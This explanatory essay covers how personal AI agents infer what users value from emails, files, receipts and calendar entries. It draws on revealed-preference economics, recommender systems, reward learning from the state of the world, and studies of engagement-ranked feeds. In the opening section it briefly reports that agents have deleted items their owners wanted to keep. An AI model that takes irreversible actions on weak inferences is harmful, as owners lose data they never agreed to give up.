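# Inferring what a person values from their emails, files, purchases and calendar

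## What an agent can see, and what it tries to infer

A personal agent is a language model that can access someone's accounts or files and act in them, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK) names OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark among the agents that now read email and shop for their users. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) says that Google's Tasks in Gemini, which acts for people through their Google Workspace accounts, is free in six countries. A personal agent learns about its user mostly from digital traces, which are records of what the person did or received, such as emails, files, receipts and calendar entries.

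Suppose the owner types "clear out my inbox". Taken literally, this means deleting every email, which hardly anyone who types those words wants. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that agents should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way. The agent finds a landlord's two-line reply about a deposit, forty receipts, a school newsletter, and a long thread with a sister who stopped writing in 2021, and the request contains no rule for sorting them. "Delete what I don't need" would not settle this either, because what the owner needs depends on what the owner plans to do and cares about. The agent therefore has to judge what this person values, and agents have already deleted things that their owners wanted to keep.

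The agent bases that judgement only on the messages its searches turn up, not on the whole inbox. The model issues a search request (a "tool call"), the mail or file service returns the items that match, and software places a selection of them in the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), which describes a Google product with this kind of access, explains that a selection is necessary because Gemini 3's window holds a million tokens, or word fragments, and one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude.

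### Four kinds of record

An email contains its sender, recipients, time, subject, text and attachments. Other people sent most of the emails in an inbox, so nearly all of this is evidence about them. The owner adds a little by opening, starring, answering or moving a message, or by leaving it alone. These actions are ambiguous. A message marked unread may be one that she read in a notification preview, is saving for the weekend or dreads opening. Leaving a message in the inbox may not be a decision at all, because messages stay there by default. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, warn economists about passive choice, in which people accept a default, often because they procrastinate.

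Mail services add labels of their own. Google's *Organize your emails into categories* lists five for Gmail (Primary, Social, Promotions, Updates and Forums), and users cannot create others. These are surface categories, which a system can read off a trace without knowing the trace's history. "Old file" and "concert ticket" are surface categories too. Google describes Updates as automated confirmations, statements and reminders that "may not need immediate attention", a description that fits a hospital's automated reminder about a scan as well as it fits a parcel notice. Google also says that classifications change over time as users move messages or unmark spam, but from these corrections the system learns where a message belongs, not why it matters.

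Files come from the owner more often than emails do, but browsers also fill a downloads folder and phones back up every screenshot. An agent can see each file's name, type, size, location, dates and contents. The contents can be very revealing, as with a diary, but the record doesn't include the owner's reason for keeping the file. A folder that nobody has opened for nine years may hold old installers or the only scans of a grandmother's letters, and an agent that can open the scans still can't tell whether the original letters are safe. A draft resignation letter doesn't show whether its author handed it in or how she feels about it now.

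A purchase record typically gives the item, price, date, seller and delivery address, but usually not who the item was for. It can therefore be weaker evidence of the buyer's values than the money spent suggests. Venkatachary lists several similar errors among the known limitations of Google's product. The model may infer that a user is a heavy metal fan from a receipt for tickets that were a birthday present for a brother, or recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it. Sometimes another record supplies the missing information, as a refund notice would for the book, but the user's data may not include the brother's birthday.

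Calendar entries record plans. An entry appears when the owner types it in or when someone else's invitation arrives. Its possible contents are unusually easy to list, because calendar programs exchange entries in a standard format. *RFC 5545 iCalendar* (Desruisseaux, 2009) sets out the fields: a start, an end, a short summary, the *intended* venue, the organiser, and the people invited, with whether each person's participation is required or optional. Each invitee's status is "needs action" until someone changes it to accepted, declined, tentative or delegated. The event itself can be tentative, confirmed or cancelled. None of these values shows whether anyone attended. The standard includes "completed", with a field for the exact time, but only for to-do items. (Software makers may add values of their own.) So an accepted invitation to a parents' evening looks the same the next morning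 whether the parent attended or got stuck at work. Entries can also stay on the calendar after they stop being relevant. A yearly anniversary keeps repeating after a separation, and one of Venkatachary's examples is a model that suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.

### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

The hope of reading wants off conduct is much older than personal agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, of the form "this person prefers X to Y", and credits the economist Paul Samuelson with the most explicit proposal, in 1938, to define preferences by choices and drop all reference to mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chose X from some set of options that also contained Y. In symbols, where C(B) stands for whatever she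 chooses from a set B:

X ≽ Y if and only if, for some B, X ∈ C(B) and Y ∈ B.

The definition requires both the choice and the menu, B, but a digital trace usually records only the choice. A hotel receipt doesn't list the hotels that were full, for example, so anyone who infers preferences from receipts has to guess what was in B.

Even when an agent knows what options a person has, "what he prefers" can mean three different things. Suppose a man gets an email from a wine merchant every day, opens nearly all of them, and orders a case a month. An agent clearing out his inbox could leave these emails alone, switch him to a weekly digest, or unsubscribe him. His behaviour suggests leaving them alone. This is his revealed preference, the one an observer infers from his choices. If the agent asks him while he is boarding a train, he says one a week would be plenty. This is his stated preference,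 the one he reports when asked. If he spent a quiet evening looking over his total wine orders for the year and his doctor's last letter, he would unsubscribe and be glad of it a month later. This is his endorsed preference, the one he would stand by on reflection, whatever his habits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "ideally considered" preferences, which are similar to endorsed preferences. These are the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, with no errors of reasoning. The entry notes that there seems to be no easy way to work them out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. An agent can look up what the man did and ask him what he wants, but it has to estimate what he would endorse.

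What a person endorses can differ from what is in their interests. Beshears and colleagues contrast revealed preferences with "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests, and Gabriel separates what someone would want if rational and informed from what is objectively good for them. If the wine buyer thought carefully and decided to keep the emails and the wine against medical advice, an agent that unsubscribed him would be overruling him, even if it served his interests.

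A stated preference should not automatically take priority either. Beshears and colleagues hold that economists should give self-reports some weight but cannot take them at face value. They also accept that some choices reveal a legitimate preference without second-guessing, such as a ten-year-old picking chocolate ice cream over vanilla. In many other cases, they argue, a choice mixes what the person truly prefers with mistakes. Many decisions about an inbox probably need no second-guessing, but the record doesn't show which ones.

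### Why values are harder to read than preferences

An aisle seat is something a person can prefer. Being present for one's children is something a person can value, and it gives her reasons in a great many choices that have little else in common. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept, because it ranks two options and carries no information about why one is better. Values such as health, honesty or beauty are "thick": they describe a thing and evaluate it at once. On their account people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and a system that knows only the rankings is unlikely to extend them to new cases in ways the person would endorse. (Gabriel uses "values", roughly, for facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. Here the word means what matters to a particular person.)

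A preference for aisle seats is about as easy to infer as any, because airlines offer much the same choice on every flight and the booking records which seat the traveller picked. But the reason for the preference matters when the options change. Someone who chooses the aisle for legroom may well accept a window seat in an exit row, while someone who wants to reach the toilet without climbing over strangers will not.

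An agent cannot directly see that a parent values being present for their children. It has to infer this from scattered records like a declined meeting at five on a Thursday, a fee for swimming lessons and a ticket for the earlier train. Much of the time parents spend with their children, such as an evening playing with Lego, leaves no record. The records that do exist support opposite readings. A mother who accepts late calls four nights a week may care more about her work than about her children, she may be paying for their school, or she may care most about being present for them and know she is failing.

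In a model of choice from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Her calendar and bank statement record what she decided. An agent has to infer from this how she weighed her values, and from that what the values are, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that decisions alone may not contain enough information. They also describe "preferential gaps", pairs of options where neither is better but the two are not equal either. In these cases the person has no ranking to infer, even though a record of the option she took suggests one.

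### From inference to action

An agent may store what it infers in a user profile, which is a system's description of a person, kept as numbers or as sentences ("vegetarian; flies in the morning; likes heavy metal"). *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the profile's role in a formula. An ordinary agent selects its next action a by a policy π(a | s, h), where s is the current state of the task and its surroundings and h is the agent's own internal state, including anything it has retrieved from memory. A personalized agent uses π(a | s, h, p), where p represents the user's preferences, so the same request can produce different actions for different people. The paper distinguishes explicit preferences, which the user has specified, from implicit ones, which the system has inferred from behaviour or context. The two can look alike in a list of sentences.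 If "likes heavy metal" was inferred from tickets the user bought for a brother, an agent that reads the profile but not the receipt can't detect the mistake.

The harm a wrong entry does depends partly on how confident the system is in it. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the inferences it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose an agent marks 2,000 messages for deletion and is 99% confident, for each, that the owner will not miss it. If the agent is well calibrated, she should expect to lose about 20 messages she wanted. If it is right only 95% of the time, she will lose about 100, and she could not have known this from the agent's stated confidence. A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. If an owner wants half her mail, a system that gave every message a 50% chance of being wanted would be perfectly calibrated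 but would not help decide which half to keep.

There are four competing views of what an agent should do in this position. The first is that behaviour reveals preferences, so the wine buyer's clicks and orders are the best evidence available and the agent should leave the merchant's emails alone. The second is that behaviour leaves preferences undetermined, because the same clicks and orders fit both a man who enjoys wine and a man who wishes he could stop, and more of them won't show which he is. The third is that the worth of a message or file is personal and depends on its history with its owner. A promotion may be rubbish to one recipient and a keepsake to another, so the agent can't decide what to delete by category. The fourth is that the agent should ask, because the owner can often say in one sentence what the agent would otherwise have to guess.

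A person can hold more than one of these views at once. The views differ on how accurately models recover preferences from records, which categories of records give a misleading picture of a person, whether more records can replace asking the owner, and what has happened when agents acted without asking.

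## The view that behaviour reveals preferences

Someone who holds that behaviour reveals preferences will trust the wine buyer's orders over his remark that one email a week would be plenty. He gave up nothing to make the remark, but he bought each case of wine with money he could have spent on something else. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* defends a similar idea, called "demonstrated preference", and gives the example of a man who spends five dollars on a shirt, which shows that he preferred it to any other use he could have found for the money.

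Reports have further weaknesses. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. The same person may well express a different preference when an agent asks "Do you still want these promotional emails?" than when it asks "Shall I stop your wine offers?"

### What consistent choice requires

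Paul Samuelson turned to choices partly because of what an observer can know. At the start of his 1938 paper in *Economica*, he argued that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could explain behaviour only circularly: a woman bought a hat because it gave her more utility, and we know it did because she bought it. He then made the same criticism of the theory that had replaced utility. If economists can't learn by introspection how utility behaves, many will doubt that they can learn that way how much tea a person would give up for a little more coffee. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he also had the practical aim of telling from a consumer's choices whether she was better or worse off after prices changed.

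The view that behaviour reveals preferences does not require denying that people have minds. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) rejects the popular image of the young Samuelson as a committed behaviourist, and finds that from about mid-1938 he favoured ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another. The view is most plausible as the modest claim that choices are evidence of a ranking the person really has.

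Choices reveal a ranking only if they are consistent. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who buys A when she could have afforded B never buys B when she could have afforded A. Suppose films cost £4 and e-books £2 one month, and a customer spends £18 on four films and one e-book. One film and four e-books would have cost her £12. The next month the prices swap, and she spends £18 on one film and four e-books, when her first basket would have cost £12. Each month she could have bought the other basket and had £6 left, so if she prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of baskets can produce both purchases.

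Longer loops cause the same trouble, as when someone's choices put A above B, B above C and C above A. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that followed from Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem. Afriat showed that a set of purchases could have come from a consumer maximising a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if the purchases contain no loop with a strict preference in it. An observer who has the prices and the purchases can therefore check whether a stable ranking could explain a person's purchases, without asking the person anything. This tests only consistency, and people can consistently buy things they later regret.

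### From purchases to predictions

Recommender systems, the software behind "you may also like", apply the idea to large numbers of people, whose records include many things they did by accident. Many customers won't rate what they buy, so these systems rely heavily on implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as a click or purchase, that a system treats as a sign of liking. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) presents an influential method built to recommend television programmes.

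Hu and colleagues compute two numbers from r, the number of times a user has bought or watched an item. The preference, p, is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence, c, is 1 + αr, and they got good results with α = 40. They separate the two because how often someone chooses an item can differ from how much she likes it. For example, she may watch her favourite film once and a fairly pleasant series every week. But a repeated choice is less likely to be an accident, so repetition raises c and leaves p at 1.

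The system then gives each user u a list of numbers, x_u, and each item i another, y_i, so that multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results predicts p. It looks for the lists that minimise

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ (Σ ‖x_u‖² + Σ ‖y_i‖²).

The first sum covers every pair of user and item, including the great majority with no recorded interaction. Squaring gives large errors more weight, and c does the same for errors about well-supported preferences. The part after λ penalises large numbers, which keeps the system from fitting every quirk in the data.

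For example, the system might have learned two dimensions from other people's purchases, one for coffee and one for babies. Coffee beans score 1 on the coffee dimension and filter papers score 0.9. On the baby dimension, a bath toy scores 1 and nappies score 0.9. If λ is 10, a shopper called Ana scores 201 ÷ (201 + 0.81 + 10), or 0.95, for coffee, and the same formula gives her 0.79 for babies.

| Item | Times bought (r) | Preference (p) | Confidence (c) | Predicted preference |
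|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee beans | 5 | 1 | 201 | 0.95 |
| Filter papers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Bath toy | 1 | 1 | 41 | 0.79 |
| Nappies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

The filter papers show why the method is useful. Ana has never bought any, but the system gives that absence a weight of 1, compared with 201 for the beans, so it recommends filter papers to her. Recommending nappies is a mistake if she bought the bath toy for a colleague's baby. Hu and colleagues warn that a purchase may be a gift or may have disappointed the buyer, and that a television may be on while the viewer is asleep.

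Gifts mislead the method less when it also counts the products a person hasn't bought. A real shop sells many baby products, and Ana has bought almost none of them. With a hundred unbought products like the nappies, the prediction for nappies drops to 0.28. With a hundred unbought coffee products, the prediction for filter papers drops only to 0.62, because five purchases of beans outweigh far more unbought products than one purchase of a bath toy does. This would help less with someone who buys a present for the same niece every month.

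Hu and colleagues tested the system on about 300,000 television set-top boxes. It learned from four weeks of viewing and ranked the programmes for each box by how much it predicted the household would like them. They then checked the rankings of the programmes people watched the following week, leaving out any they had already seen. A random ranking would put these halfway down, at 50%. Ranking by general popularity put them at 16.5% on average, and the best version of the new method put them at 8.4%. Part of this improvement came from the confidence numbers. With the model size held fixed, using the raw counts as preferences gave 13.4%, p alone gave 10.5%, and p with c gave 8.6%.

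That is good evidence that past behaviour predicts later behaviour, and that treating some behaviour as weaker evidence than the rest improves the predictions. It is less direct evidence of what people like, because the test counted what households watched. Hu and colleagues themselves say that the purpose of a recommender is not to predict what people will do anyway.

A system can also learn from one person alone. In 1994 Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described the Calendar Apprentice, which learned from its users' scheduling. It suggested the length, place, day and time of a new meeting, and the user could accept each suggestion or type over it. Over about five years of combined use, it learned several thousand rules. Its suggestions got worse when a new semester changed people's routines, then improved as new meetings came in. Typing over a suggestion is a clear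 sign that it was wrong, but accepting one is a weaker sign that it was right, because the suggestion was the default.

### What a tidy folder shows

Most files come with no record of the choices behind them, such as the decision to keep a scan. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that an agent can learn what people value without such a record, because people have usually been acting on their surroundings before the agent arrives. In their main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking about that room for some time, so she was probably taking care not to break it.

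To make this precise, they ask how likely the present state s₀ would be if Alice cared about a given set of things, which they represent by weights θ. The answer adds up every past that could have led to s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ).

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that Alice acts nearly at random when little is at stake and nearly always picks the best action when a lot is. It searches for the reward parameters θ that make the present state most likely, then adds the result to whatever Alice explicitly asked for. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the same inference as a choice from a menu of all the states the room could have been in. An agent that knows how rooms work can imagine those alternatives, such as a room with a broken vase, but it can't tell from a receipt which hotels were full.

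The same reasoning applies to files. Suppose an owner asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a folder of old scans that nobody has opened for nine years. The neighbouring folders have gaps in their numbering and recent dates, which suggest that the owner has cleared out this part of the disk four times. Assume that if she didn't care about the scans, there was a 50% chance she would delete them at each clear-out. They would then have had a 1 in 16 chance of surviving all four. If she did care, they would certainly have survived. An agent that began with even odds should now be about 94% sure that she wants them. By this argument, a folder's age can be evidence for keeping it, even if nobody opens it.

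But if she has never cleared out that disk, the scans would have survived whether or not she cared about them. Their survival is then no evidence that she values them, and the agent's estimate returns to 50%. Shah and colleagues found the same weakness in one of their own tests. They put the vase in a far corner where Alice had no reason to walk. The robot knew where she had started, inferred that she was indifferent to vases, and broke it. When it didn't know where she had started, it considered more possible pasts, including some in which she would have had to step round the vase, and it left the vase alone. A personal agent could avoid this mistake by treating a file's survival as evidence only where the owner had an opportunity to delete it.

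The algorithm did well in the other tests, all in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot, which had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and picked more. Similarly, an agent that finds a folder where someone has filed each month's receipts under the right tax year could infer that it should file the next month's. In another test, a battery was missing and a toy train was running. The algorithm kept the train running, though it inferred both that Alice wanted this and that she didn't want batteries, since the two explanations were almost indistinguishable.

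The algorithm's estimate of how long Alice has been acting also matters. When it overestimated the time, it still worked out what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it got worse at learning what to do, because picking only two apples in a hundred steps would mean Alice didn't want apples much. Shah and colleagues describe their assumptions as unrealistic, especially that the robot knows how its world changes with and without human action. This is a serious gap on a computer, where files stay on the disk by default. A surviving file is therefore weaker evidence of care than an intact vase in a busy room, which people have to step round.

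### General user models

Language models let a system combine all these kinds of evidence and write its conclusions in sentences. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. It takes observations (screenshots, notifications, emails or anything else a model can read) and writes propositions about the user, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on screen, the system gives "is invited to a friend's wedding" a confidence of 1.0 and "needs to buy or rent a suit" a confidence of 0.4, because the invitation doesn't mention a suit.

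Four modules do the work, starting with a privacy check.

1. The Audit module looks at each new observation before anything else happens. It asks what kind of information this is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether it should go further, and it consults what the system already knows about the user's habits of sharing. If someone types a bank password, the module should block the observation.
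2. The Propose module writes an explanation of what the user seems to be doing, then a proposition, and then a confidence from 1 to 10. It also estimates how quickly the proposition will go out of date.
3. The Retrieve module searches the existing propositions for related ones. It matches words first, favours recent and varied results, and then has a language model sort them into identical, similar and unrelated.
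4. The Revise module rewrites old propositions in the light of new ones. "Periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" had a confidence of 6. Then the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and the two became "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

Going out of date has a formula. If a proposition's relevance to a search is r, the Retrieve module multiplies it by exp(−2α × age), with age in days and α specific to the proposition. At α = 0.1 a proposition keeps about 37% of its relevance after five days, and at α = 1 almost none. (Some of the paper's examples run the scale the other way and give 1.0 to the slow-fading "is a Ph.D. student".)

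Shaikh and colleagues first tested the system on email. Eighteen people, most of them from a university, gave it their last 200 messages from Gmail's Primary category. Each judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They rated 76% of the full system's propositions accurate, including all of those it had given its highest confidence.

The cut-down versions were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%, even though one of them read each email with no memory of the others. So the accuracy came mostly from the language model's reading of single messages. Retrieval and revision together improved the confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the proposition is right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the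 version that revised without retrieving scored 0.36.

A score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 or so that a system would have scored by attaching 76% confidence to every proposition, without telling good propositions from bad. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence if the next step is to delete something. The perfect record at the top of the scale suggests that the system could at least pick out some propositions that an agent can rely on.

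For an agent that has to guess what someone values, the content of those propositions matters more. Participants marked both "is likely a frequent traveler" and "is annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu" as correct, but only the second would help much with an inbox. Shaikh and colleagues observe that uncomfortably perceptive propositions often had lower confidence. Some errors came from giving too much weight to one part of a person's life, such as a hobby or a recent purchase. In another case, the system mistook the contents of a phishing email for the participant's own interest, with what the participant called "a decently high confidence rating".

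The second study was smaller and closer to real use. Five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or of those acquaintances, let an assistant named Gumbo watch their screens for five days. It only gathered information on the first day, then made suggestions after that. Participants rated 79% of the sampled propositions accurate. Shaikh and colleagues describe the Brier score of 0.28 as calibrated, though assigning 50% confidence to every proposition would have scored a better 0.25. An agent shouldn't read Gumbo's confidence scores as probabilities, even if the errors were again mostly on the cautious side.

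Participants gave a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions a 6 or 7 out of 7. Gumbo worked out one person's budget, roommate and move-in date for a cross-country move from what was on their screen, and drew up a schedule. It recorded that another participant enjoys planning trips, so it offered honeymoon ideas but left the planning to them. This is close to inferring a value, because the participant cared about doing the planning as well as about the trip. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out.

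Gumbo decides whether to interrupt by weighing costs. Let P be the chance that a suggestion is useful, B its benefit, F the cost of showing a useless one and M the cost of withholding a useful one. Gumbo speaks up if PB − (1 − P)F is greater than −PM, which comes to

P > F ÷ (B + F + M).

The same rule could govern deletion. If losing a wanted file is 98 times as bad as keeping an unwanted one, and B and M are both 1, the agent should delete a file only when it is more than 98% sure the owner doesn't want it. But Gumbo estimates how bad each mistake would be from the same propositions it uses for everything else. An agent that hasn't inferred that the scans are of a grandmother's letters will underestimate both the chance that the owner wants them and the harm of losing them. Shaikh and colleagues limited the harm from such errors by having Gumbo carry out only suggestions without irreversible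 side effects.

### How Google's product selects what to read

Shaikh and colleagues' system writes its description of the user in advance. Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a person's Gmail, Photos and other Google services, gathers much of the information it needs when the user asks a question. Venkatachary calls this selection "context packing". It uses dense retrieval, among other tools, which represents texts as lists of numbers and looks for texts close in meaning to the query. A search for "hotel" can therefore find an email that mentions only a "reservation at the Marlowe".

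In Venkatachary's example, a user asks for restaurants near her hotel on a coming trip. The model searches her recent emails for the trip, then looks for things she didn't mention, such as earlier restaurant bookings, to judge what she likes. It can also draw on her saved places, photos, past chats, searches and YouTube history. The hotel's address is a fact that the request left out, but the earlier bookings are revealed preferences, which the model uses much as Samuelson's observer would.

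Users choose which services to connect, and the connections are off by default. They can also correct the model, for example by saying that they don't eat meat, so even this product takes some account of stated preferences. Its design makes the selection step critical. If the search finds the booking but not the complaint the user sent to the restaurant the next day, even sound reasoning will start from the wrong evidence. Venkatachary lists known errors but gives no figures for how often they occur.

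### What the view predicts

If behaviour reveals preferences, an agent makes mistakes because it has seen too little behaviour or interpreted it badly, so it should make fewer mistakes as records grow and models improve. For example, an agent might infer from a purchase of heavy metal tickets that the buyer likes the music, then correct that inference when it finds his message to his brother.

Some evidence supports the part about records. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, had 15 people download their own data from several companies and give it to agents running on Claude models. In one task, the agent had to pick a person's real Amazon purchases over the next three months from a list that included 40 decoys. With Amazon data alone, its top five picks included at least one real purchase 86.6% of the time. Adding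 the person's Google and YouTube activity raised this to 90.0%. In the other task, the agent suggested YouTube videos on subjects the person had never explored there. Participants said they would want to watch 45% of the suggestions based on YouTube data alone, and 58% when the agent could also see their searches, purchases and posts. The second result supports the view more strongly because participants judged the videos themselves, without knowing which data each suggestion was based on.

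More of the same kind of record may help less. Hu and colleagues found that training on more than four weeks of viewing added little. They had expected heavy viewers to be easier to predict than light ones, but their predictions were about as good for both, apart from households with almost no history. They suggest that this is because the busiest televisions had several people watching them. A defender of the view can accept that explanation, because the records were plentiful but belonged to a family, so they didn't show any single person's preferences. On this account, the view's prediction holds for records that are about the right person and cover parts of life the agent hasn't yet seen.

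The claim about models can also be tested. Shaikh and colleagues used open models to avoid sending anyone's email to an outside company, and they acknowledged that closed models performed better. A stronger model reading the same 200 emails should therefore be right more than 76% of the time. It should improve on propositions about what people care about as well as on those about where they work. If accuracy on propositions about what people care about stopped rising while models and records kept improving, that would be evidence against the view.

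## The view that behaviour does not settle what a person values

Netflix has relied heavily on viewing figures to judge its recommendations. In a 2014 keynote, Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out that someone who loves a series and someone who can't stop watching it produce the same figures. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, use Hunt's example to criticise their own field, recommender systems, where designers often ignore what users say when it conflicts with what they do.

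Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that implicit feedback predicts behaviour very well. Their objection concerns people who say one thing and do another. If such a person doesn't understand what he really wants, his behaviour is the better guide. But if he is unhappy with his behaviour and wants to change it, a system that learns from it will reinforce the habit. The wine buyer could be in either position, so even predicting his next order to the day would not show whether a system should help him place it.

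### A model of a divided user

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to argue that a platform can harm its users even if it aims only to improve their welfare. The harm occurs in their model without the pursuit of profit, which people often blame for feeds that users regret.

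They divide the user into an impulsive self ("system 1") and a reflective self ("system 2"), who look through a stream of posts or videos together. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "span".
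- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. They call this "moreishness".

A visit starts with the items the reflective self wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of these on average, and she gains v − W from each. After that she has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. The totals are

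benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit. The term p/(1 − p) causes the problem because it increases the number of items viewed and reduces the benefit. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items. Suppose also that the platform makes its content harder to stop viewing without changing anything else.

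| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises the length of visits will settle on visits of 15 items, at which the user gains nothing by coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user always ends up with no gain when moreishness is the only thing such a platform can change. If the platform makes its content any more moreish, she quits, and the platform could not work out why from data that showed her visits getting longer.

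She can also benefit from longer visits. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to about 0.93 because the content held her interest for longer, she would again view 15 items, and her benefit would be 30. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which of these has happened.

Content can also keep people longer by giving them less each time, as when someone has to watch a series of instructional videos because nobody made a short one. Similarly, a bank that emails "you have a new message" and makes customers log in to read it will get more clicks than one that puts the message in the email.

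The model makes simplifying assumptions, such as that every item comes from the same distribution and that the user correctly estimates what a visit is worth to her. A more controversial assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues did not derive from data, is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks that behaviour reveals preferences could reply that the guest wanted the crisps, and that his later regret is weak evidence against this because he gave up nothing to feel it.

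Even in this model, some behaviour is informative. The reflective self decides whether to visit, so a user who keeps coming back must expect to gain something, though it may be very little. By the same reasoning, signing up for a newsletter may be better evidence of wanting it than opening it is.

### What Twitter users were shown and what they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw the tweets before the researchers asked about them. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten most recent tweets from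 the accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the other set. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm seems to serve people's revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly for politics.

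This can prove only so much, because users said that overall they liked the algorithm's choices about as much as the latest tweets from people they had chosen to follow. Their ratings differed for one kind of content, which fits the claim by Kleinberg and colleagues that some content is like crisps and some is like salad.

Stated preferences had a problem too. When Milli and colleagues built a timeline for each person from the tweets he or she had said yes to, it was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from political opponents. Someone who wants, on reflection, to hear the other side might not endorse the timeline that their own answers produced. (Each timeline drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so there may have been few civil opponents to include.)

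Three years later, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch on the same platform, now called X. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), 715 users filled in a survey covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds against the same values. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that matched them.

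The cause seems to be that X's algorithm gives a user's rare replies much more weight than her many likes, and the posts people reply to tend to clash with their values, according to Fast Company Middle East. This partly supports the view that behaviour reveals preferences, since an algorithm that relied on likes might do better. But X can't tell from the replies alone that a reply often means "I object". A personal agent reading an inbox has the same difficulty, because a user may answer a letting agent within minutes and her best friend after a week.

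Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Researchers assigned 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Yet the engagement feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, so records of that activity alone would not have revealed the difference in enjoyment. The result may not carry over to other networks, because Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment was short.

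A feed can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 Americans. Over seven weeks, switching from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and moved their political opinions to the right. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Clicks recorded after such a change are partly evidence of the algorithm's influence.

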